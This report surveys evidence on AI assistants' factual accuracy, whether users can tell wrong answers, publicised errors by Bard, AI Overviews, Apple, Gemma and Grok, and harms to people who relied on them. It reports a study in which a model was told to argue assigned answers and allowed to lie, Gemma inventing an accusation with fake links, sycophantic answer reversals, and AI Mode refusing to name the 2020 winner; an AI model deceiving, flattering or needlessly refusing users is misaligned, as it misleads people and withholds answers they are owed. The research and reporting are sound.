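The clearest progress is in closed-book tests. The best results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have risen steeply since the test began.

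| Results from | Highest score | Highest share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (GPT-5 and Grok 4) |
| Artificial Analysis, earlier in 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| Artificial Analysis, later in 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

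The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because the test changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were faulty or ambiguous. Most models score lower on the new version, so the table probably understates the improvement.

There is less evidence about the assistants themselves. The EBU report compares the BBC's results from two rounds, 362 answers from December 2024 and 237 from May and June 2025. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size. Gemini accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed none.

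The BBC also changed products between the rounds, using business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first and free versions in the second. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o both times, which may be why its accuracy did not change. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models used in both rounds, so the results apply to the products of 2025 and are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

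Over the same period, refusals to answer fell from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% across the whole EBU study. The EBU report also cites a larger change measured by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of NewsGuard's questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of replies containing false information nearly doubled. Web search had enabled the chatbots to answer questions about every story, including stories for which the available pages were unreliable.

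AI Overviews gave more right answers after the change to Gemini 3, but the cited pages fully supported fewer of them. The two Which? tests can't show a trend, because the second dealt only with money and used different marking criteria.

Better closed-book scores don't guarantee similar gains on everyday questions. A model that has learned more facts will make fewer mistakes about coal coke, but it can still repeat an old capital gains tax rate from an outdated page. The best evidence of progress on everyday questions would come from asking assistants the same ones over a long period and grading the answers the same way each time. Full Fact plans to publish further assessments over the next year, which may provide that evidence.

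## Can users tell when an answer is wrong?

People who see only the answer do little better than chance at telling whether it is right. Users seldom open the sources, and repeated use doesn't teach them how reliable an assistant is unless they find out which of its answers were right.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. They tested three models that are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) on multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. For each answer, they calculated the probability the model assigned to that answer being correct. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, but not that probability, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

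The models' confidence matched their accuracy much better than people's confidence in the answers did. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader.

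The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People may overestimate today's assistants by less because the assistants are right more often, but that wouldn't help users pick out the answers that are still wrong.

In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations saying that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically ran to 115 words and its short ones to 34. People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should, but they also had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even though the extra words didn't help them tell right from wrong. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, because people tend to prefer detailed replies.

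Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were also no better at judging the model's answers on it. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's responses.

### Do people learn from experience?

A single answer may show few signs of being wrong, but someone who uses the same assistant for months might learn how far to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test this over a shorter period.

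Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. Many had surprising answers. For example, a helium balloon inside a car that accelerates forwards also moves forwards, and if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, the jar was half full on day 9. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university. In the first two, they got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

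Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each, and answered each question again. The adviser was usually a language model that had been secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure was how many people switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

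In Experiment 1, the 123 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, about which they had been very unsure, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. People did learn from the feedback, but most still followed the adviser that had always been wrong. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7.

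Experiment 2 was the same except that its 128 participants never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference to the shares who switched, which were 90%, 88% and 89%.

The first two experiments had taken place at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned its 420 participants to see the correct answers or not. It also set a harder test, in which the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among those who saw the correct answers along the way, 67% switched if the adviser had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who didn't see them, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

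Everyone who switched in this experiment gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it seems to have left them more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake. The second case is closer to using a current assistant, which is right most of the time.

Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and got only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so much of the persuasion came from the argument and not from the recommendation alone.

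Experiment 4 compared human advisers with the model, which was now GPT-5. The participants were American adults recruited online, and some of them acted as advisers with the same instructions as the model. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%.

| Experiment and adviser | Correct answers shown? | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong |
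|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

A good record helped the model far more than it helped the human advisers. The advisers had to defend answers assigned at random, often on topics they didn't understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when they were right, they could give poor reasons. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". The experiment therefore compares a fluent model with amateurs and doesn't show that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a teacher.

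The human advisers were less persuasive than GPT-5, which had the benefit that they misled fewer people. In the last conversation, they won people over 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, and the difference between its two rates fell just short of statistical significance.

Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and found that people resisted the model's false answers better than its true ones only if they had been confident to begin with. Being right gave the model a persuasive advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who were 50% sure of their original answer, and about 17 points with people who were 90% sure. But people mostly ask about things they are unsure of. Strong confidence wasn't a reliable guide either, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence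 were wrong.

Resisting a false answer also didn't make people warier of the adviser. Without feedback, participants in Experiment 3 accepted 81% of the true answers but only 48% of the false ones when the model argued against their view in the first four conversations. They had evidently noticed something wrong with the false arguments. But by the fifth conversation, they were no less likely to follow an adviser that had given them only false answers.

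The experiments' design limits how far these percentages apply to ordinary use. No consumer assistant is wrong every time, and most errors are accidents, not attempts to change someone's mind. Participants earned nothing for being right and weren't supposed to look anything up. The no-feedback results come only from students, and five short conversations in one sitting don't represent months of use well. The experiments are much better evidence about whether people learn without feedback than about how often assistants mislead them.

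### How often people check

Outside the laboratory, people can look things up, and most say they do. Warren, Eser and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, report the 2025 survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Only 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and only 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

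Browsing records show much less interest in the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. The data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*.

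The comparison between 8% and 15% is observational. Google may show summaries more often for questions that can be answered in one sentence, and people would click less on those anyway. A visit without a click also doesn't prove that someone believed the summary, since they may have already known the answer or checked it elsewhere. But the 1% figure does show that people rarely use the links inside a summary to check it.

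Surveys give higher figures because they record what people say they would do. Reeves reports that in the British study by Ipsos, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one link to a media site in a response, and 34% said so about a Google search with an AI Overview. People probably overstate how often they check.

According to The Decoder, the 2026 Digital News Report found that 4% of people in 27 countries and territories always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including the large majority who don't get news from chatbots, so the share among chatbot users must be higher. Among chatbot users who click through, 44% say they do so to verify facts, a more common reason for them than for people arriving from search engines or social media.

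### What helps?

A feature that makes people more sceptical of an AI's answer doesn't necessarily make them check it, and people who check don't necessarily find the error or change their minds. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make this distinction in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies. The review is about chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a shop's service bot or a hospital's medical assistant, but it draws mostly on related experiments because they found few direct studies. All 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI's output, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism.

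People's trust in an answer better matches its reliability when the wording reflects the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the model had sounded sure when its confidence was high and unsure when it was low. In those ratings, people estimated more accurately how likely answers were to be correct, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

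However, a confidence label has to be accurate to help users. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues showed each person a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, including a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots carried a sign of high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged about 3.77 and wrong ones about 3.62, so the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

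All of these effects were small. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator they had seen no longer affected their trust, but the correctness of the answer had a very large effect. In separate interviews, eight users disagreed about what a confidence score meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

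This experiment doesn't show how confidence labels affect checking, because participants only looked at a screenshot and gave ratings. Blanchard and colleagues found more promising results from telling people where a particular AI system tends to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. They also describe an experiment in which explanations had the opposite effect, as people who got an explanation with the answer rated the answer more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions.

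**Decisions.** In the same experiment, explanations led people to rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources and visible contradictions within an explanation led them to rely less on wrong answers. Since even random links can increase trust, the benefit of sources in ordinary use probably depends on the few people who open them.

Knowing better when to trust an assistant may not be enough to improve people's decisions. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. They knew which answers to doubt but didn't know the correct ones. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An honest "I'm not sure" is most useful to someone who can then look up the answer.

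### Do disclaimers change behaviour?

The notice that an assistant can make mistakes is the easiest of these measures to add, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Those who saw the standard warning took ChatGPT's advice about as often as those who didn't. In another study, a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't reduce the influence of the false claims they then read.

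A third experiment gave 400 people an AI's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But the measures generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI.

Jones and colleagues also warned participants in the first two experiments that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In Experiment 2, roughly nine in ten switched to the adviser's answer anyway. Every participant got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether more would have switched without it.

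These results aren't surprising, since the same notice appears under every answer. Blanchard and colleagues add that a company's marketing can cancel the notice's effect by presenting the product as reliable. More targeted warnings might work better, but none of the 18 studies tested whether people scrutinise some kinds of content more closely than others.

### Why everyday use teaches so little

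Participants in the feedback groups learned the correct answer within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Ordinary users rarely get such feedback. They mostly ask about things they don't know, so it is hard for them to notice an error themselves. Jones and colleagues point out that the consequences of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear. Even then, someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the cause was the assistant's advice on the application or something else. Some questions, such as those about history or a quarrel with a friend, may never get a decisive answer.

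Suppose someone asks an assistant 200 questions and it gets 20 of them wrong. If they happen to learn the truth about one answer in 20, they will typically discover one error and see nine answers confirmed. If they count only those ten, they will correctly estimate an error rate of 10%. But if they assume that the other 190 answers were fine because nothing went wrong, they will estimate 0.5%.

Noticing errors may not be enough either. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of chatbot users recalled getting a false or inaccurate answer in the previous month, and all of them were still regular users. Continuing to use an assistant can be reasonable, since it can be useful despite its mistakes. But knowing that it is sometimes wrong doesn't tell users which answers to doubt. Asking the assistant whether it is sure is a poor substitute for feedback, because a sycophantic model may withdraw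 a correct answer as readily as a false one.

Users can quickly tell when some answers are wrong. A spreadsheet formula usually works or fails at once, and someone who arrives to find a shop closed knows the opening time was wrong. People can learn from this how well an assistant handles formulas and opening times, but not how well it answers questions about tax or medication, where an error may take much longer to show.

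## How does a wrong answer become a public embarrassment?

An assistant's error becomes public only when someone recognises it and can show it to others. Users often miss errors, so the ones that become famous tend to be those that someone already knew were false or that hardly anyone could take seriously.

### An error in Google's own advertisement

Google announced Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, on 6 February 2023. It promoted Bard on Twitter with a short animation in which the chatbot suggests James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to share with a nine-year-old. One suggestion was that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004.

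The news agency Reuters was the first to spot the mistake, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event on 8 February, according to the agency's report in TechCentral. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. A Google spokesman said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that the company was starting a programme of outside testers that week. A few days later, Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, warned that this kind of AI could produce a "convincing but completely fictitious answer" (Fortune, 2023).

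Bard may have garbled a real event, since NASA had announced in September 2022 that Webb had taken its own first direct image of a planet outside our solar system. TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* (2023) suggests that the statement "might not have been a mistake after all". But most readers would take "the very first pictures" to mean the first by any telescope. Google had also chosen this answer to show what Bard could do, in an advertisement that called Bard "a launchpad for curiosity" (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*).

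### Screenshots of glue and rocks

Within about a week of Google launching AI Overviews in the US in May 2024, users were posting screenshots of its errors. One overview recommended non-toxic glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, and another claimed that geologists advise eating a rock a day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the rock answer was real and traced it to the satirical newspaper The Onion.

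Other screenshots were fake. Quartz's list of viral answers included one that told a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google said the dangerous overviews about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. A fake takes moments to make, and readers can't tell whether a screenshot is fake by repeating the search, because the real answer may have changed since.

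Google explained the genuine errors in a post of 30 May, *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discuss the question. A geological software maker had republished the Onion article on its site, so the overview drew on that. The suggestion about glue came from a discussion forum.

Google added that the faulty overviews generally appeared for uncommon queries. That description fits the question about eating rocks better than the one about making cheese stick to pizza, which is an ordinary cooking question.

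Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited satire and forum posts as sources and stopped showing overviews for some nonsensical questions. Android Authority judged that Google had only partly admitted fault. On 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reported that the recommendation to put glue on pizza persisted.

Google's post also reported that the company had found a policy violation on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries that produced an overview. This is not an error rate, because the policies cover harmful and obscene content, and a wrong date or a misread source would usually not violate them. Google said only that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it had long shown above search results, and gave no accuracy figure for either.

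### The BBC's complaint to Apple

Apple brought its notification summaries to the UK in December 2024. Within days, one of them condensed three BBC alerts into a line that began "BBC News, Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, charged with murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC reported that the other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. It complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly.

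The BBC had more reason to object than most users, because the false story carried its name. In November, a similar summary had turned a New York Times report about an arrest warrant into "Netanyahu arrested". A journalist at the investigative website ProPublica posted a screenshot, which the BBC could not verify.

Apple did not respond to the BBC until January. By then, AppleInsider recounts, another summary had declared the darts player Luke Littler world champion after only his semi-final. City AM's *Apple to fix AI tools after being accused of ‘misleading’ headlines* reports another that falsely said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple promised an update to make it clearer when AI had written a summary, but this would not have prevented the false headlines.

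Press groups said this was not enough. Then a Washington Post columnist found another false summary, of the paper's own alerts, that began "Pete Hegseth fired", according to SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized those for other apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn, although Apple described the suspension as temporary. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, a condition no current language model could meet.

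### A senator and a model for developers

At a Senate hearing in October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, asked a Google representative about false claims made by Gemma, a family of small Google models. The claims were about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who has sued Google. Blackburn then discovered that Gemma also made false claims about her.

Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* reports that when someone asked Gemma whether Blackburn had "been accused of rape", it invented a story involving a state trooper, prescription drugs and non-consensual acts. Gemma gave links to news articles as evidence. Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that nobody had ever made such an accusation, that the links led to error pages and unrelated stories, and that the year given for her campaign was wrong.

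According to Android Authority, Google replied on X that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and that it had never intended the model for that use. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, but continued to offer it to developers.

Blackburn rejected this in a second letter, summarised in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). She wrote that developers had already copied the model into hundreds of applications, so removing it from one site did not contain it. She also pointed out that Gemini did not invent accusations when given the same question, which in her view proved the harm was avoidable.

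She is right that Google can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The comparison with Gemini shows that Google could prevent this falsehood in a consumer product, but a single question can't show that it could prevent every falsehood. False claims about two conservatives also don't establish the political bias she alleges, because nobody in this exchange compared them with Gemma's answers about other politicians.

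### Fact-checkers and Grok

On 5 March 2026, days after the US and Israel began striking Iran, Elon Musk encouraged users of X to check posts with Grok. Three days later, an account posted a video of a burning building beside Glasgow Central Station, with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv. When users asked Grok about the video, it described "firefighters tackling a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building".

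Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) matched the clip to footage of the Glasgow fire that the BBC had also used. When another user asked about a genuine photograph of the same fire, Grok repeatedly said it was AI-generated. Grok later posted an apology for misidentifying the video. Before that, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, it had changed its answer to say the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, which was also wrong.

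In another case, Grok said a real video of fires in Tehran showed a 2017 wildfire in California. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to revise its answer to match a correction users had added. Grok replied that it had checked its sources again and that the clip still matched the wildfire.

Full Fact also tested chatbots systematically from February 2026. Just before publishing each fact check, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several involved more than one model, and Grok made or contributed to 23 of the 33. ChatGPT also placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, naming a street, a date and the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted the footage.

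Publishing a fact check often helped. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window corrected itself after the fact check came out. But when Grok stopped accepting a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, it began denying that he was the mayor.

### When Google's AI Mode would not name Biden

The most telling case from the second half of 2026 involved a refusal to answer, not a false statement. Late on 27 October, a Bluesky user posted a screenshot of AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, declining to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election and pointing to official results instead. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that others got the same reply the next day, although AI Mode readily named Donald Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. Trump has long claimed falsely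 that he also won in 2020, and critics accused Google of protecting him.

Google explained that AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records, but that there was a "technical gap" for 2020. AI Mode had the same problem with the 2022 Senate races. By the evening of 28 October, it was naming Joe Biden as the 2020 winner. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) found that the Gemini app had named him all along.

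Google's account is plausible, because a system that can't verify an answer should sometimes decline to give one. But *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026) notes that journalists got Biden's name when they connected through other countries, a difference Google did not explain. Nobody outside the company can check whether the cause was a fault or a decision.

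A month earlier, a chatbot had caused trouble by answering correctly. The US government launched it on America.gov on 29 September, and it contradicted Trump about the 2020 election, climate change and term limits. It then stopped answering some political questions. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) attributes this change to the White House. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot continued to debunk other claims by Trump.

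### How the companies replied

| Case | Who exposed it | First public response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Reuters | Stressed the need for testing | Google began a programme of outside testers |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Users | Called the errors "isolated examples" | Google limited satire and forum posts and showed fewer overviews |
| Apple summaries, 2024–25 | BBC | Declined to comment | Apple suspended the feature for news apps |
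| Gemma, 2025 | Senator Blackburn | Said the model wasn't meant for factual questions | Google removed it from AI Studio |
| Grok, 2026 | Full Fact and journalists | None from the company | Grok posted an apology |
| AI Mode, 2026 | Users | Conceded that the reply wasn't the most helpful | AI Mode named Biden within a day |

The only apology in the table came from Grok, and it has little value because a language model can write an apology as easily as it wrote the error, and the text doesn't commit xAI to anything. X did not reply to RTÉ or to Australia's AAP FactCheck, which published *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*.

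Companies more often object, sometimes fairly, that people used the product in an unusual way. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested their models through a channel for developers rather than in the consumer apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google then tried the same claims on the Gemini website and found that it "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks of many of these claims were already online. Full Fact's results show that such articles can change an answer, so Google's test can't show what users would have seen when the claims were new.

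In an earlier case, Google Lens, which answers questions about pictures, presented a fake image of a stabbing on a British train as a still from a BBC report. Google responded that users could click a thumbs-down button (Full Fact, *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train*, 2025), but someone who believes the answer has no reason to click it.

Correcting a single answer is quick and ends the story, but similar errors remain unless the company also fixes their cause. Suspending the feature is the surest remedy, and OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025. Suspension also removes accurate answers, so companies seem to do it only under heavy pressure. Apple took about a month to do so, even though the BBC had initially given it the exact wording of a false headline.

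### How incident databases work

Two public databases collect cases like these. One is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a link to a report of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors decide whether the event qualifies and file later reports about it under the same incident number, so fifty articles about one false headline should count as one incident.

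The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that works from news articles and automates more of the process. Each entry has a title, a short summary, an explanation of why the event is an "incident" or a "hazard", labels and a list of articles. An incident has directly or indirectly led to harm, while a hazard might lead to harm. AI writes the summary and explanation. The OECD marks both "[AI generated]" and warns readers not to report them as its official views.

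The warning is sensible because the entries contain mistakes. The title of the OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) overstates what happened, since Google only removed the model from one site. A Delaware court has only allowed Starbuck's case to proceed, but the explanation in the OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* treats this as confirming "the seriousness of the allegations" and presents his claimed injuries as fact. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* concerns a false statement by Grok about an association, but its labels classify the association as a business.

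These databases help researchers find cases and the articles about them. To know what an assistant wrote or what a court decided, a researcher still has to read the original documents. Both databases rely largely on published reports, so they leave out most cases that journalists miss.

### Why press coverage is not an error rate

Journalists need a story that readers can grasp in a sentence. Advice to put glue on pizza is ideal, because readers can tell it's bad without looking anything up, and a screenshot serves as both evidence and illustration. An outdated capital gains tax rate is far more likely to cost someone money, but it is duller and harder to spot.

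Errors about people and organisations with press offices also get more coverage. Blackburn could write to Google's chief executive as a senator, and the BBC could report its own complaint, but a plumber may never find out that an assistant has invented a criminal conviction for him. Occasionally an investigation uncovers a case that no user had reported. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes an FBI case in which a man allegedly manipulated AI Overviews to support his false claim to be a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

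Whether an assistant answers in public also matters. Grok replies in public threads on X, where fact-checkers are already looking for false claims. DFRLab, an American research group that studies online disinformation, counted 312 replies by Grok to questions about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). Most answers from ChatGPT and Claude are visible only to the person who asked. In Forum AI's test of news questions, Claude made factual errors about as often as Grok, yet none of the embarrassments described here involved Claude.

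Even a complete list of errors doesn't give an error rate unless we also know how many questions were asked. Full Fact's 39 errors don't give one either, because the charity doesn't report how many answers were right and it chose claims that were already misleading people. Suppose an assistant answers a billion questions in a year and gets 2% wrong. If the error rate then halves while the number of questions triples, wrong answers rise from 20 million to 30 million, so journalists have more errors to find even though the assistant is more accurate.

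### Do embarrassments do lasting damage?

Bard's mistake is the usual evidence that a wrong answer can badly hurt a company, but no one can say how much of the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value it caused. Reuters' report on that day's trading also blamed Google's event, which gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of Google Search. Microsoft had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's technology the day before, and Microsoft's shares rose by about 3% as Alphabet's fell. Investors seem to have been worried that Google was losing its lead in search, and the error gave them one more reason to worry.

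The loss didn't last either. Alphabet's shares were above their earlier price by mid-May 2023 and finished the year up more than 50%. They fell again, by 4.4%, in February 2024, after Gemini produced historically inaccurate images such as Black Nazi soldiers. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people and restored it that August. The recovery in the shares shows that neither episode crippled the company, though they might have risen further without the errors.

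Usage has kept growing too. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, the share of people asking AI factual questions tripled between 2024 and 2026, a period that includes most of the cases above. Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 and misidentified photographs of starving children in Gaza that summer, yet RTÉ's data show an average of 1.27 million mentions of Grok a day before the war with Iran, and 1.8 million on the day it began. Usage is a weaker test for AI Overviews, because Google shows them to people who never asked for them.

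Public embarrassment has hurt particular features, such as Apple's summaries, more than the companies that make them. It may also reduce public trust over time. Most people in the institute's 2025 survey didn't say they trusted ChatGPT or Gemini, and many of them have probably heard more about the assistants' famous mistakes than they have seen ordinary answers. The surveys didn't cover the reasons for people's distrust, so they can't show whether stories about glue and rocks are keeping anyone away.

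## What has happened to people who relied on wrong answers?

People have lost money, jobs and sometimes their health after relying on an assistant's wrong answers. Lawyers' losses are the easiest to document because courts publish their rulings. Injuries to patients are much harder to trace because the conversations that led to them are usually private.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

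A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

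In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors describe how their patient developed bromism, or bromide poisoning. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) is bad for people. He could find advice only on eating less sodium, so he decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was well two weeks after he left.

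The blood test and his recovery leave little doubt that bromide made him ill. ChatGPT's role is less certain. His doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought the answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT may have made a true statement that he then applied to his diet.

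The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the patient's account believable but doesn't show what he read. The exchange also shows that an accurate answer can be dangerous if it leaves out a warning, and a test of factual accuracy would miss that omission.

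Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Newer assistants seem to handle the question better. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, but he found that their health answers left things out in ways a reader wouldn't notice. The case had by then been in the news for over a year, so the test is weak evidence of how the same chatbots would handle a danger nobody has written about.

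### Health advice above the search results

In January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving false and misleading health information. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous". Many of these patients struggle to keep weight on, and those who lose too much may be unable to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

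Another overview listed a Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). A Pap test looks for changes in the cervix, so a woman with a clear result might wrongly dismiss symptoms of vaginal cancer. The charity Eve Appeal repeated the same search and got a different overview. The mental health charity Mind said some overviews about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

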